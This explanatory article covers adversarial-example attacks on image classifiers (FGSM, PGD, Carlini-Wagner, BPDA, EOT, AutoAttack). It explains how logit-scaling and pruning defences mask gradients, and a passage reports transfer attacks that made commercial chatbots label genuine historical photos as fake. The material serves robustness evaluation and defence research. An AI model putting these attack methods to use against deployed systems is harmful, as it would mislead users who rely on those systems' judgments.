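# Pruning, logit and image-transform defences against adversarial examples, and which of them survive adaptive attacks

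## Adversarial examples and the attacks used to test defences

An adversarial example is an image altered slightly so that a classifier gives it the wrong label. The classifier, here always a neural network, assigns each image to one of a fixed list of classes. The alteration is often too small for a person to notice. Researchers have studied the effect in neural networks since about 2013 and have proposed many defences, which prune the network, change its output scores, or process the image before classification. Most of these defences looked strong at first, but Carlini, Athalye and colleagues found in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) that most had been tested incorrectly or incompletely, and better attacks broke them. Judging a defence therefore requires understanding how the attacks work and recognising that a failed attack is only weak evidence of robustness.

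### Scores, norms and budgets

An image enters the network as a list of numbers x, one for each pixel in each colour channel, usually rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. The network turns them into one score per class. These scores are the logits, z₁ to zₖ for k classes, and the classifier's answer is the class with the largest logit. The softmax function converts logits into positive numbers that add up to 1, which people read as probabilities:

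pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(zₖ))

Training needs a measure of how wrong the network is. The usual one is the cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class s:

L(x, s) = −log pₛ

Suppose a three-class network gives an image the logits 4, 1 and 0. Softmax converts these to probabilities of 0.936, 0.047 and 0.017. If the first class is correct, the loss is about 0.07; if the second is correct, it is about 3.07. Training adjusts the network's weights to lower the loss, whereas most attacks keep the weights fixed and adjust the image's pixels to raise it.

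The literature mostly uses three norms to measure how "slightly" an input has been changed. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) describes all three. The L0 norm counts the pixels that differ, the L2 norm is the Euclidean length of the change, and the L∞ norm is the largest change to any single value. If an attacker moves one pixel of a grey image by 0.03 and another by −0.04, the change has an L0 norm of 2, an L2 norm of 0.05 and an L∞ norm of 0.04. None of the three matches human perception exactly.

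The perturbation budget, ε, is the largest change the attacker may make in the stated norm. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, a common budget is 8/255 in L∞, or about 0.031, which means each pixel value may change by up to 8 of the 255 steps in an 8-bit image. Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that real attackers need not respect such a limit, but argue that a model that fails within a small, well-defined budget will almost certainly fail under more realistic conditions too.

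### Why an attack gives only an upper bound

Robust accuracy is the share of test images that the classifier still labels correctly after the worst change the budget allows. Searching for that change by brute force is impractical. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, and a budget of 8/255 allows up to 17 levels for each, so the number of permitted images has more than 3,700 digits. Random sampling is also likely to miss rare failures. Carlini and colleagues estimate that a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of exposing a system that fails once in a billion trials.

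Testers run an attack and measure the fraction of images that the model still classifies correctly. This fraction is an upper bound on true robust accuracy, because some of those images may have an adversarial example nearby that the attack missed. A lower bound requires a mathematical proof that no permitted change alters the model's label, and such proofs are much harder to get for large networks.

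A model's accuracy under one attack is only an upper bound on its robust accuracy, and that bound can be too loose to be useful. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, tested a CIFAR-10 model whose designers had reported 31.4% robust accuracy. It kept 89.48% accuracy under one gradient attack and 0% under another at the same budget. The two attacks used the same search procedure and differed mainly in the loss they maximised.

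### How tiny changes add up

That invisible changes can alter a label at all seems odd until one looks at a linear classifier, as Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy did in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014). Such a classifier multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds up the results. Say that a positive total means "7" and a negative total means "3". Take four pixels with values 0.6, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.5, and weights 0.5, −0.3, 0.2 and −0.4. The score is

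0.30 − 0.12 + 0.10 − 0.20 = 0.08

and the answer is "7". An attacker with an L∞ budget of ε = 0.1 lowers each pixel that has a positive weight by 0.1 and raises each pixel that has a negative weight by 0.1. The pixels become 0.5, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.6, and the score becomes

0.25 − 0.15 + 0.08 − 0.24 = −0.06

which is a "3". The score fell by 0.14, which is ε times the sum of the absolute weights: 0.1 × (0.5 + 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.4). No other change within the budget lowers it further.

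The effect is modest with four pixels, but a handwritten digit from MNIST, another standard collection, has 784. If every weight has size 0.05, the absolute weights sum to 39.2, and the same ε = 0.1 moves the score by 3.92. Random noise of the same size, with a coin toss deciding the direction for each pixel, typically moves the score by only 0.14 because the changes mostly cancel. Under a fixed L∞ budget, the attack's effect on the score therefore grows with the number of pixels. Goodfellow and colleagues tried the attack on a linear classifier trained to tell 3s from 7s. At ε = 0.25, its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99%, although people could still read the digits.

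It is less clear whether the same account explains deep networks. Goodfellow and colleagues thought it did, because designers build these networks from nearly linear parts to make them easy to train. Carlini and Wagner found some support for this, as the logit of the wrong class rose almost linearly along the straight line from an image to its adversarial example, with a correlation above 0.9. But *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that the two images lie on different linear pieces of the network's function, and that the function has more bends in the attack's direction than in a random one. Both findings can hold, since a path with many small bends may still run nearly straight. However, the network is not strictly linear around the image, so the arithmetic above, which is exact for a linear classifier, is only suggestive for a deep one.

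### FGSM, PGD and the Carlini-Wagner attack

In a deep network, the attacker finds the harmful direction using backpropagation, the procedure that computes gradients during training, because the weights do not show that direction directly. The gradient ∇ₓL(x, s) gives, for every pixel value, how fast the loss rises as that value rises.

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, uses this gradient once:

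1. Run the image through the network and compute the loss for the correct class.
2. Compute the gradient of that loss with respect to the pixels.
3. Discard the gradient's size, keep its sign, and move every pixel value by ε in that direction.

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, s))

For the two-class linear classifier, this gives exactly the optimal change. It takes little compute and often works: at ε = 0.25 it made one unprotected MNIST network misclassify 89.4% of digits. But the gradient describes the loss only close to x, so when the loss surface is curved, a single large step can miss the points where the loss is high.

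Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps and looks again after each. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the standard test. For an L∞ budget it runs as follows:

1. Start at a random point within ε of the original image.
2. Compute the gradient and move every pixel value by a small step α in the direction that raises the loss.
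3. Clip any value that has left the range from x − ε to x + ε, or the valid range from 0 to 1.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, then restart from other random points and keep any success.

xₙ₊₁ = clip(xₙ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xₙ, s)))

If a pixel began at 0.50, the budget is 0.03 and a step takes the pixel to 0.534, the attack moves it back to 0.53. Adversarial training is a defence built on the same procedure. It trains a network on adversarial examples generated against it as it learns.

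Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starts around each of several test images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. They tested only ordinary and adversarially trained networks, so their results are weak evidence about networks whose gradients a defence has made unreliable. Croce and Hein found faults in PGD as people commonly use it. The fixed step size is a guess, the loss stops rising after a few iterations so running more adds little, and cross-entropy is sometimes a poor loss to maximise.

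The attack that Carlini and Wagner designed turns the problem around. It looks for the smallest change that makes the network answer with a particular wrong class t, which makes it a targeted attack. (An untargeted attack accepts any wrong label.) In its L2 form it minimises a sum of two terms:

‖x′ − x‖₂² + c · f(x′)

f(x′) = max( (largest logit among the classes other than t) − zₜ, −κ )

The first term keeps the change small. The second falls as the target's logit catches up with its strongest rival. With logits of 4, 1 and 0 and the second class as target, f is 3, and it reaches zero when the target draws level. The constant κ sets how far ahead the target must get before the attack stops pushing; at κ = 0 drawing level suffices. The procedure has these steps:

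1. Write each pixel as x′ = ½(tanh(v) + 1). Since tanh lies between −1 and 1, the pixel stays valid whatever value v takes.
2. Choose a value of c and adjust v by gradient descent to minimise the sum.
3. If the result has the target label, try a smaller c; if it does not, try a larger one. Carlini and Wagner ran 20 rounds of this binary search in their comparisons, with 10,000 descent steps in each.
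4. Keep the successful image with the smallest change, and compare that change with the budget if there is one.

Of the seven candidates for f, cross-entropy was the worst and needed changes about three times as large as the best. Because of the softmax, the target's probability barely responds to the pixels near the original image and then responds sharply, so no single c balances the two terms throughout the search. The logits respond much more evenly.

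### What the attacker knows

All three attacks need the gradient, and therefore the model's weights. They are white-box attacks, in which the attacker knows the model, its weights and the defence. Carlini and colleagues justify giving the attacker this much knowledge by citing an old rule of cryptography, that a system should stay secure when everything about it is public except a small secret that its owner can easily replace. Random numbers drawn afresh for each image qualify as such a secret, but the design of the defence does not.

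Attackers without access to the target model's weights have two main methods. In a transfer attack, they compute adversarial examples on their own model and try them on the target. This often works because different networks tend to misclassify the same examples. Raising κ in the Carlini-Wagner attack produces examples that are misclassified with higher confidence, and these transfer better. In a query attack, they send the target many slightly different images and use its outputs to search for one it misclassifies. Those outputs can be scores for every class or only the predicted label.

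A white-box attacker can do everything a transfer or query attacker can, so robustness against the best white-box attack implies robustness against the other two, but not the reverse. Testers can therefore tell that something is wrong with a white-box attack if transferred images fool the model more often than the attack does.

### Gradient masking and the answers to it

Defences have usually failed because of gradient masking, which makes gradients useless to the attacker but leaves the adversarial examples in place. An early case was defensive distillation, which trains a second network on the softened outputs of a first. It appeared to cut the success rate of attacks from 95% to 0.5%. Carlini and Wagner's *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* (2016) showed that the attacks failed because the trained network had very large logits. Multiplying the logits 4, 1 and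 0 by ten, for example, gives the first class a softmax probability within a trillionth of 1. In 32-bit arithmetic this rounds to exactly 1, so the gradient of the cross-entropy loss becomes zero and PGD cannot make progress. The multiplication doesn't change the label the network gives any image, so the adversarial examples remain. Carlini and Wagner modified a standard attack by shrinking the logits and making two other minor changes, and it fooled the network on 96.4% of MNIST images.

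*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) describes three ways a defence's design can deprive an attacker of useful gradients. The defence may contain a step with no usable derivative, such as rounding. It may act at random, so that the gradient from one run misleads the attacker about the next. Or it may pass the image through so many repeated computations that the gradient vanishes or explodes. In the last case, the attacker can sometimes avoid differentiating through the repeated computation by searching only among images that it leaves unchanged.

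To overcome such obstacles, an attacker needs an adaptive attack, designed after the defence is complete, with full knowledge of it, and limited only by the stated threat model (the assumptions about what the attacker wants, knows and may do). *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) concludes that adaptive attacks cannot be automated. Still, two techniques recur often enough to count as standard tools.

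**Backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA)** answers defences with a step that has no useful derivative. Suppose the defence applies a function g to the image, such as JPEG compression or a reduction in the number of colour levels, and then passes g(x) to the network. Rounding makes g flat almost everywhere, so its true gradient is zero. The attacker runs the real g forwards, so that the loss is the true loss of the defended system, but computes gradients through a smooth stand-in h that behaves like g. A defence that cleans an image is supposed to leave it nearly unchanged, so h can simply be the identity, h(x) = x. The formula then becomes

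∇ₓL(g(x), s) ≈ ∇ᵤL(u, s), evaluated at u = g(x)

The attacker cleans the image, takes the network's gradient at the cleaned image, and applies the step to the uncleaned one. Each step is slightly wrong, so the attack needs more of them. When Athalye and colleagues also replaced the cleaning function with its stand-in on the forward pass, the attack worked far worse or not at all.

Thermometer encoding replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, so that with ten levels 0.66 becomes 1111110000. A tiny change to the pixel usually changes nothing in the row. To get a usable gradient, the BPDA attack replaced each sudden switch from 0 to 1 with a gentle ramp on the backward pass. An adversarially trained network with this encoding had seemed to keep 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.031. BPDA reduced that to 30%, below the 47% measured for adversarial training without the encoding.

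**Expectation over transformation (EOT)** answers randomised defences. If the defence applies a random transformation r to each image, the attacker raises the average loss over many draws. The gradient of an average is the average of the gradients, so the attacker samples n transformations at every step and computes

∇ₓE[L(r(x), s)] ≈ (1/n) · (∇ₓL(r₁(x), s) + … + ∇ₓL(rₙ(x), s))

The idea came from work on physical objects. In *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2017), Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues wanted an object that would fool a classifier from any angle, so they averaged over simulated viewpoints, lighting, camera noise and printing errors. They 3D-printed a turtle with the resulting colour pattern, and the classifier labelled it a rifle in 82 of 100 photographs and a turtle in 2.

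The procedure is the same against a defence. One defence randomly resized each image and padded it with a random border. The strongest attack in the paper that proposed it used a small fixed set of sizes and positions, and left 32.8% accuracy on images the network had originally classified correctly. Athalye and colleagues instead sampled from the whole range of sizes and positions and reduced accuracy to 0%, even though they counted an attack as successful only if the network misclassified the image ten times out of ten. An attacker can combine EOT with BPDA against a defence that is both random and non-differentiable.

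### AutoAttack

Designing an adaptive attack takes skill, and designers of defences have an obvious reason not to try too hard. Croce and Hein therefore assembled AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that needs no tuning:

- APGD-CE is PGD on the cross-entropy loss with a step size that starts at 2ε and halves when progress stalls, after which the search resumes from the best point so far.
- Targeted APGD-DLR runs the same search towards up to nine wrong classes in turn, with a loss built from ratios of differences between logits.
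- Targeted FAB looks for the smallest change that carries the image across the boundary into another class.
- Square Attack is a query attack that tries random changes, up to 5,000 of them, and uses only the model's scores.

An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. The second attack uses a ratio in its loss to counter gradient masking. The untargeted loss divides the correct class's lead over its nearest rival by the gap between the first and third largest logits. Logits of 4, 1 and 0 give 3/4, and logits of 40, 10 and 0 give 30/40, which is the same value, so scaling up the logits no longer masks the gradient.

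AutoAttack is not tailored to the defence it tests. Croce and Hein had to alter it for randomised models by averaging 20 gradients at each step. They present it as a minimal test, not the ultimate attack.

### Image-reading systems in use today

Adversarial images are harder to dismiss as harmless now that people ask chatbots whether a photograph is genuine. In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) ran ordinary PGD against public CLIP models, which represent images and text in a shared numerical space, and transferred the results to commercial systems whose weights they did not have. They altered eight photographs of well-documented historical events to bring their representations closer to that of the phrase "fake news", mostly within a perturbation budget of 8/255. Claude Opus 4.6 then called the photographs fake in 37.5% of trials,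 GPT-5.4 in 67.5% and one Gemini 3 model in every trial. Pictures full of readable text were harder to disguise, and the researchers raised the budget to 32/255 for some of them.

Newer models can still be fooled. In examples from *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026), published in October, GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 all describe elephants when shown a slightly altered picture of a pizza. These are selected examples and don't show how often the attack succeeds. *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026), from the same month, describes existing transfer attacks as having limited success on closed commercial models and aims to improve it.

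## Weight pruning with scaled logits

Defensive distillation failed because it made the logits very large, which stopped the standard attacks without removing any adversarial examples. Two years after that became known, *Defending DNN Adversarial Attacks with Pruning and Logits Augmentation* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2018) proposed enlarging the logits directly, by multiplying the last layer's weights by a constant. It combined this with weight pruning, which permanently sets some weights to zero. Attacks succeeded much less often in the paper's tests. But a short proof shows that the multiplication cannot make a network harder to fool, so any improvement it produced must come from attacks that stopped working properly.

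### The method and the reported results

Engineers prune networks mainly to make them smaller. Wang and colleagues trained a network with four convolutional and three fully connected layers normally, then pruned it in 20 rounds. In each round they removed weights close to zero, taking 10% of the remaining weights in the fully connected layers and 5% in the convolutional ones, and retrained the rest. This left about 12% of the fully connected weights (0.9²⁰) and about 36% of the convolutional weights (0.95²⁰). The finished network was seven times smaller than the original.

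They then replaced every weight w in the last layer with τ · w. They call this logit scaling "logits augmentation". They tuned τ to make the defence work as well as possible, but don't report its value.

The original networks were 99.4% accurate on MNIST and 80% on CIFAR-10, and neither step lowered their accuracy. The tests used 1,000 images from each dataset and three white-box attacks: FGSM, the Carlini-Wagner attack and the basic iterative method (BIM), which is essentially PGD without the random start. This table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded.

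| Attack | ε | MNIST, original | MNIST, pruned | MNIST, pruned and scaled | CIFAR-10, original | CIFAR-10, pruned | CIFAR-10, pruned and scaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untargeted FGSM | 0.1 | 9.0 | 7.4 | 1.1 | 84.6 | 70.3 | 24.6 |
| | 0.15 | 17.0 | 8.7 | 1.1 | 86.3 | 75.3 | 24.5 |
| | 0.25 | 45.6 | 20.2 | 1.1 | 87.1 | 80.9 | 25.0 |
| Targeted FGSM | 0.1 | 1.97 | 1.17 | 1.04 | 17.71 | 11.2 | 11.12 |
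| | 0.15 | 4.52 | 1.68 | 1.5 | 14.78 | 10.5 | 11.25 |
| | 0.25 | 12.0 | 4.04 | 3.87 | 11.49 | 10.1 | 11.16 |
| Targeted BIM | 0.1 | 3.89 | 3.14 | 2.71 | 63.59 | 25.3 | 43.41 |
| | 0.15 | 14.81 | 9.9 | 7.9 | 65.83 | 23.8 | 44.9 |
| | 0.25 | 39.64 | 31.26 | 21.12 | 65.73 | 19.3 | 41.2 |
| Carlini-Wagner | none | 99.6 | 96.97 | 95.93 | 99.54 | 85.0 | 83.9 |

The defence looks strongest against untargeted FGSM, whose success rate on CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.1 fell from 84.6% to 24.6%. It was much less effective against the Carlini-Wagner attack, which still succeeded on 83.9% of CIFAR-10 images. Wang and colleagues acknowledge the difference but do not explain it.

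### Why scaling changes no label

Let h be the list of numbers that reaches the last layer. The layer has a set of weights wᵢ for each class i and usually a constant bᵢ, called the bias, so the logit is zᵢ = wᵢ · h + bᵢ. Suppose first that the defence multiplies the weights and the biases by the same positive number τ. Every logit zᵢ becomes τzᵢ, and for any two classes i and j

τzᵢ − τzⱼ = τ(zᵢ − zⱼ)

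The right-hand side has the same sign as zᵢ − zⱼ, so the logits keep their order and the predicted class stays the same for every image. An altered image is therefore an adversarial example for the scaled network exactly when it is one for the unscaled network, and the two have the same robust accuracy for every norm and budget. *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019), which introduced one of the four attacks in AutoAttack, makes the same point and adds that shifting all the logits by one constant also leaves every label unchanged.

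The formula that Wang and colleagues give changes only the weights, so the biases may have stayed as they were. In that case the new logit is

τ(wᵢ · h) + bᵢ = τ(wᵢ · h + bᵢ/τ)

and the labels are those of the original network with its biases divided by τ. Some labels can now differ, but only where two classes were nearly tied. For τ above 1, class i keeps its lead over class j as long as zᵢ − zⱼ is larger than (1 − 1/τ)(bᵢ − bⱼ). With biases of 0.1 and −0.1 and τ = 10, any lead above 0.18 is safe. The boundary between the two classes moves slightly towards one of them and away from the other, so there is no reason to expect a general gain in robustness. Since accuracy didn't fall, few labels can have changed for the worse.

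### How the gradient disappears

If the adversarial examples are all still there, why did FGSM stop finding them? The gradient of the cross-entropy loss for the correct class s is

∇L = Σ pᵢ(∇zᵢ − ∇zₛ), summed over all classes i other than s

Each term raises the logit of a wrong class and lowers that of the correct one, in proportion to the wrong class's probability. These probabilities add up to 1 − pₛ, the error term. With two classes and a lead of g for the correct one,

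1 − pₛ = 1 / (1 + exp(g))

A lead of 3 gives an error term of 0.047. If the defence multiplies the logits by ten, the lead becomes 30 and the error term falls to about 10⁻¹³. The logits' gradients grow only tenfold, which offsets little of that drop.

In exact arithmetic this would not hinder FGSM or PGD, because both use only the gradient's sign, but rounding can turn parts of the gradient into zero. Just below 1, neighbouring 32-bit numbers are about 6 × 10⁻⁸ apart, so a computer stores a probability of 1 − 10⁻¹³ as exactly 1. The part of the gradient that would lower the correct class's logit is then zero. The parts that would raise the other logits stay nonzero at larger leads, because computers store numbers near 0 much more finely than numbers near 1, but they also reach zero once the correct class's lead grows to roughly 90. When only the first part is zero, the attack gets an incomplete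 gradient that may point in a poor direction.

The lead at which an attacker loses the gradient therefore depends on the number format. *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) gives the largest rounding error as 2⁻¹⁰ for 16-bit numbers, 2⁻²³ for 32-bit and 2⁻⁵² for 64-bit. The error term drops below these values at leads of about 7, 16 and 36. An attacker who switched to 64-bit arithmetic could still follow the gradient at a lead of 30, but a larger τ would prevent this too.

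Croce and Hein showed the effect on a CIFAR-10 network from another defence. They divided its logits by 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 and ran 100 steps of PGD each time. Without scaling, nearly every entry of the gradient was zero and PGD was ineffective. Dividing the logits by a suitable constant, which doesn't change the predicted labels, was enough to give a much more accurate estimate of the network's robustness. The network's accuracy was 81.30% on unaltered images, 79.67% under their improved PGD with cross-entropy loss, and 41.16% when they replaced cross-entropy with a loss that doesn't depend on the scale of the logits.

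Large logits hinder targeted attacks much less. To reach a wrong class t, the attacker lowers −log pₜ, whose gradient is Σ pᵢ∇zᵢ − ∇zₜ, with the sum taken over all classes. When pₛ is close to 1, this is approximately ∇zₛ − ∇zₜ, which isn't small, and following it downhill closes the gap between the two logits. Large logits can therefore stop an untargeted cross-entropy attack while a targeted one still has a usable gradient, at least until it reaches its target.

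### Signs of masking in the tables

Wang and colleagues did not examine their results for gradient masking, so the analysis here is an inference from their numbers. It assumes, as their description suggests, that the scaled network is the pruned network with larger last-layer weights and no further training. It also ignores the small effect of any unscaled biases.

Under that assumption, the pruned and scaled networks have the same adversarial examples, so any difference between their columns comes from how well the attack found them. The FGSM images that fooled the pruned CIFAR-10 network 70.3% of the time at ε = 0.1 would fool the scaled network equally often. An attacker only has to divide the last layer's weights by τ before computing the gradient to get these images. The scaled network's robust accuracy at this budget is therefore at most about 30%, although its accuracy is about 75%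 when FGSM is run directly against it.

FGSM's success rate against the scaled networks also barely changes with the perturbation budget, although a working attack should succeed more often with a larger one. It is 24.6%, 24.5% and 25.0% on CIFAR-10 and 1.1% throughout on MNIST. The networks already misclassify 20% of unaltered images on CIFAR-10 and 0.6% on MNIST, so most of the recorded successes may be such images. An ε of 0.25 is also about eight times the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255, at which the most robust CIFAR-10 model that Croce and Hein tested kept only 59.53% accuracy. It would be surprising if multiplying one layer by a constant gave 75% accuracy at eight times that budget.

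The perturbation sizes also suggest that the gradient was often zero. FGSM moves every pixel value by ε unless the gradient there is zero. If it moves all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 0.1, the L2 norm of the change is 5.54, or slightly less where pixels hit the edge of the valid range. Wang and colleagues report an average of 5.43 for the original network but 1.42 for the scaled one. The second average is about 26% of the first at all three values of ε. The simplest explanation is that the gradient was zero for about three-quarters of the images, so FGSM left them unchanged. This also fits the error rate if the attack used the true labels, because the gradient would then be nonzero for the 20% of images that the network already gets wrong, and for a few more where the correct class has only a small lead.

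On MNIST at ε = 0.1, the average change was no smaller for the scaled network (2.28) than for the original (2.19), so the gradients there cannot all have been zero. Rounding may have left them pointing in the wrong direction, but the table does not show whether it did.

At ε = 0.1, BIM succeeded on 43.41% of CIFAR-10 images against the scaled network and 25.3% against the pruned one. Scaling cannot create adversarial examples, so it must have helped the attack find them, as one would expect from the gradient of a targeted attack. However, this explanation is incomplete, because BIM did worse on MNIST after scaling.

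The Carlini-Wagner attack uses differences between logits instead of cross-entropy, and its success rate barely changed when the scaling was added. The average L2 change it found rose from 3.55 to 4.31 on CIFAR-10, but the smallest successful change must be the same for both networks, so the rise reflects a worse search. The attack ran for only 100 iterations, while its designers used 10,000 per search round. It also had no perturbation budget, so its remaining failures are failures of the search and don't show that any image was safe.

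Unlike logit scaling, pruning followed by retraining produces a different network. With pruning alone, Carlini-Wagner success on CIFAR-10 fell from 99.54% to 85.0%, and the average change to the image rose from 2.06 to 3.55. Some of this may be real robustness, but the attacks were too weak to tell. BIM's success against the pruned network fell from 25.3% to 19.3% as the budget grew, which would not happen with a competent attack.

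### The grey-box test

Wang and colleagues also ran what they call a grey-box test. Their attacker has the training data and knows what percentage of each layer they pruned, but does not have the pruned network's weights. They computed Carlini-Wagner examples on the original CIFAR-10 network and tried them on the pruned one. The success rate was 18.63%, compared with 85.0% in the white-box test. They conclude that the defence is more effective in this setting.

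This is a weak transfer attack. An attacker with the data and the pruning percentages could train and prune a similar network, but the test used an unpruned one. The Carlini-Wagner attack looks for the smallest change that works, so its images typically fall just across the decision boundary of the network used to make them, and a network with a slightly different boundary can still classify them correctly. A larger confidence margin κ would have helped the images transfer, but the paper gives no value for κ. If the test counted only images that received the chosen target label, it also missed images to which the pruned network gave some other wrong label.

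An attacker who knows less is expected to succeed less often, so the lower success rate is little evidence of robustness when the white-box attack has already succeeded on 85% of images. In their conference slides, Wang and colleagues extend the grey-box claim to FGSM and BIM, but the paper reports a grey-box result only for the Carlini-Wagner attack on the pruned network without scaling.

No one appears to have published an adaptive attack on this exact defence. An attacker can undo the scaling with one division, so an adaptive attack would reveal little about that part. It is unknown how much accuracy the pruned network would keep under a well-tuned attack or AutoAttack.

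### Gradient inhibition and defensive distillation

The idea of changing the last layer came from gradient inhibition, which Liu, Liu and colleagues had proposed shortly before in *Security Analysis and Enhancement of Model Compressed Deep Learning Systems* (2018). They studied networks compressed by hashing, in which many connections share one stored weight. The more these networks were compressed, the less often FGSM succeeded against them. Liu and colleagues traced this to larger weights, which made the softmax more confident and the gradients smaller. About 68% of gradients had a size between 10⁻¹⁰ and 1 in the uncompressed network, compared with about 19% in the most compressed one, which had a 64th as many stored weights.

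They decided to produce the same effect on purpose, by pushing every weight in the last layer away from zero:

w → w + τ · sign(w)

With τ = 0.1, a weight of 0.02 becomes 0.12 and a weight of −0.3 becomes −0.4. Small weights grow proportionally more than large ones, so this is not a pure rescaling and can move the decision boundary. The proof above does not cover it. But Liu and colleagues say the purpose is to suppress the gradients that attacks use. They tested it only with FGSM and a version of FGSM for hashed networks. In those tests, average attack success fell from 87.99% to 4.77% on MNIST and from 86.74% to 4.64% on CIFAR-10.

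The MNIST figure cannot reflect real robustness. The test used ε = 0.5, which lets an attacker turn every image into the same flat grey if pixel values run from 0 to 1. The network has to give this grey image a single label, which is wrong for about 90% of the digits, so a competent attack would succeed about that often against any network.

Defensive distillation, which trains a second network on the outputs of a first, produces large logits through training. Both networks train with softmax(z/T), where T is the temperature, but the second runs at T = 1 after training. Dividing by T during training tends to make the logits about T times larger than usual. When Carlini and Wagner trained a distilled network at T = 100, the absolute values of its logits summed to 482 on average, compared with 5.8 for an ordinary network. Removing the division after training is exactly equivalent to multiplying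 the logits by τ = 100, so the proof does apply to this step.

Carlini and Wagner also tested whether training on another network's probabilities had made the distilled network more robust, and found no sign that it had. They used the modified attack that broke distillation, which changes a few pixels completely, up to a limit of 112. They had modified it to divide the logits by T, use the gradient of the softmax output and follow a simpler rule for choosing pixels. The attack succeeded on 96.4% of images against the distilled network, changing 36.4 pixels on average, and on 86% against an ordinary network, changing 45. They note that the comparison is not entirely fair, because they had adapted the attack to distilled networks.

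### When dividing the logits is not enough

Two defences that Tramèr and colleagues tested again in 2020 have similar numerical problems, but neither yields completely to a simple rescaling.

One trains a network with the Max-Mahalanobis loss. The network turns each image x into a list of features g(x), and each class has a fixed centre μᵢ. The classifier picks the class whose centre is nearest, so its logits are the negative distances −‖g(x) − μᵢ‖. Tramèr and colleagues found that the largest logit was usually near 0 and the others near −200, a gap wide enough to wipe out the cross-entropy gradient entirely in 32-bit arithmetic. Dividing the logits by a large constant, as against distillation, reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 only from 24% to 18%. They then dropped the softmax and moved each image's features directly towards the centre of a wrong class, by minimising

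‖g(x′) − μₜ‖²

for each wrong class t in turn. At ε = 0.031 this left less than 0.5% accuracy. A second version of the defence adds adversarial training, and Croce and Hein measured 43.48% for it, against the 55.0% its designers had reported. That is about what they measured for ordinary adversarial training (44.04%, on a larger network), so the special loss seems to have added little.

The other defence uses error-correcting codes. It assigns each class a row of zeros and ones and trains a separate network to predict each position. The predictions together form a new row, and the classifier chooses the class whose row is closest. This is meant to force an attacker to fool several networks at once. The designers reported 57% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.031 and nearly 40% at ε = 0.5, and took the decline as evidence against gradient masking. Tramèr and colleagues concluded the opposite,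 because accuracy at ε = 0.5 should have been close to zero. They found the cause in the code, where the loss computation was numerically very unstable. It passed each network's output through a sigmoid (which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1), took a logarithm, applied a softmax and took another logarithm.

They removed the sigmoid and the first logarithm and replaced cross-entropy with the loss from the Carlini-Wagner attack, which reduced accuracy to below 20%. They then targeted each of the nine wrong classes, started five times from different random points, and kept any adversarial example that appeared along the way, even if later steps lost it. These changes reduced accuracy to below 5%.

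### Getting a usable gradient back

Attackers can deal with large logits in three main ways. The simplest is a margin loss, here an untargeted version of the one in the Carlini-Wagner attack:

M(x, s) = (largest logit among the classes other than s) − zₛ

The margin loss is positive exactly when the network gives a wrong label. Multiplying the logits by τ multiplies the loss's gradient by τ but doesn't change its sign, so PGD with an L∞ budget takes the same steps. Croce and Hein warn that an extreme factor could in principle still cause problems, because the loss changes with the scale.

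An attacker can also keep cross-entropy and rescale the logits, which requires choosing a good scale. Division is not always the right choice. *Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training* (2021) describes an attack on a variant of adversarial training that multiplies the logits by ten while computing the adversarial examples, because for that network a larger scale gave a stronger gradient. The multiplication plays no part once the images are finished. Yu and colleagues describe an automatic choice, which divides the logits at every step by the current lead Δ of the largest logit over the second:

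L(T · z/Δ, s), with Δ treated as a constant when computing the gradient

With T = 1, the largest scaled logit always exceeds the second largest by 1. Logits of 40, 10 and 0 become 1.33, 0.33 and 0, and so do logits of 4, 1 and 0. In both cases the error term is 0.39, well above zero. Their 2025 paper derives a better value of T from an analysis of rounding errors, and reports stronger attacks on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 than with cross-entropy, margin losses or the difference of logits ratio.

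The remaining option is the difference of logits ratio (DLR), the scale-free loss in AutoAttack:

DLR(x, s) = −(zₛ − largest logit among the other classes) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎)

Here z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the largest and third-largest logits. Adding a constant to all the logits leaves the loss unchanged too. The third-largest logit is there for a reason. If the attacker divided by z₍₁₎ − z₍₂₎ instead, the loss would equal −1 for every correctly classified image and would have no gradient. As defined, it lies between −1 and 0 while the network is right and rises above 0 when the network is wrong. AutoAttack uses a targeted version for each wrong class t:

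−(zₛ − zₜ) / (z₍₁₎ − (z₍₃₎ + z₍₄₎)/2)

Croce and Hein tested attacks on 49 deterministic models. Accuracy under the targeted DLR attack was always less than 12 percentage points above accuracy under the best single attack. With cross-entropy, the gap reached 89 points. DLR removes only the problem of scale, so it can still overestimate robustness when the classifier's output jumps abruptly as the image changes.

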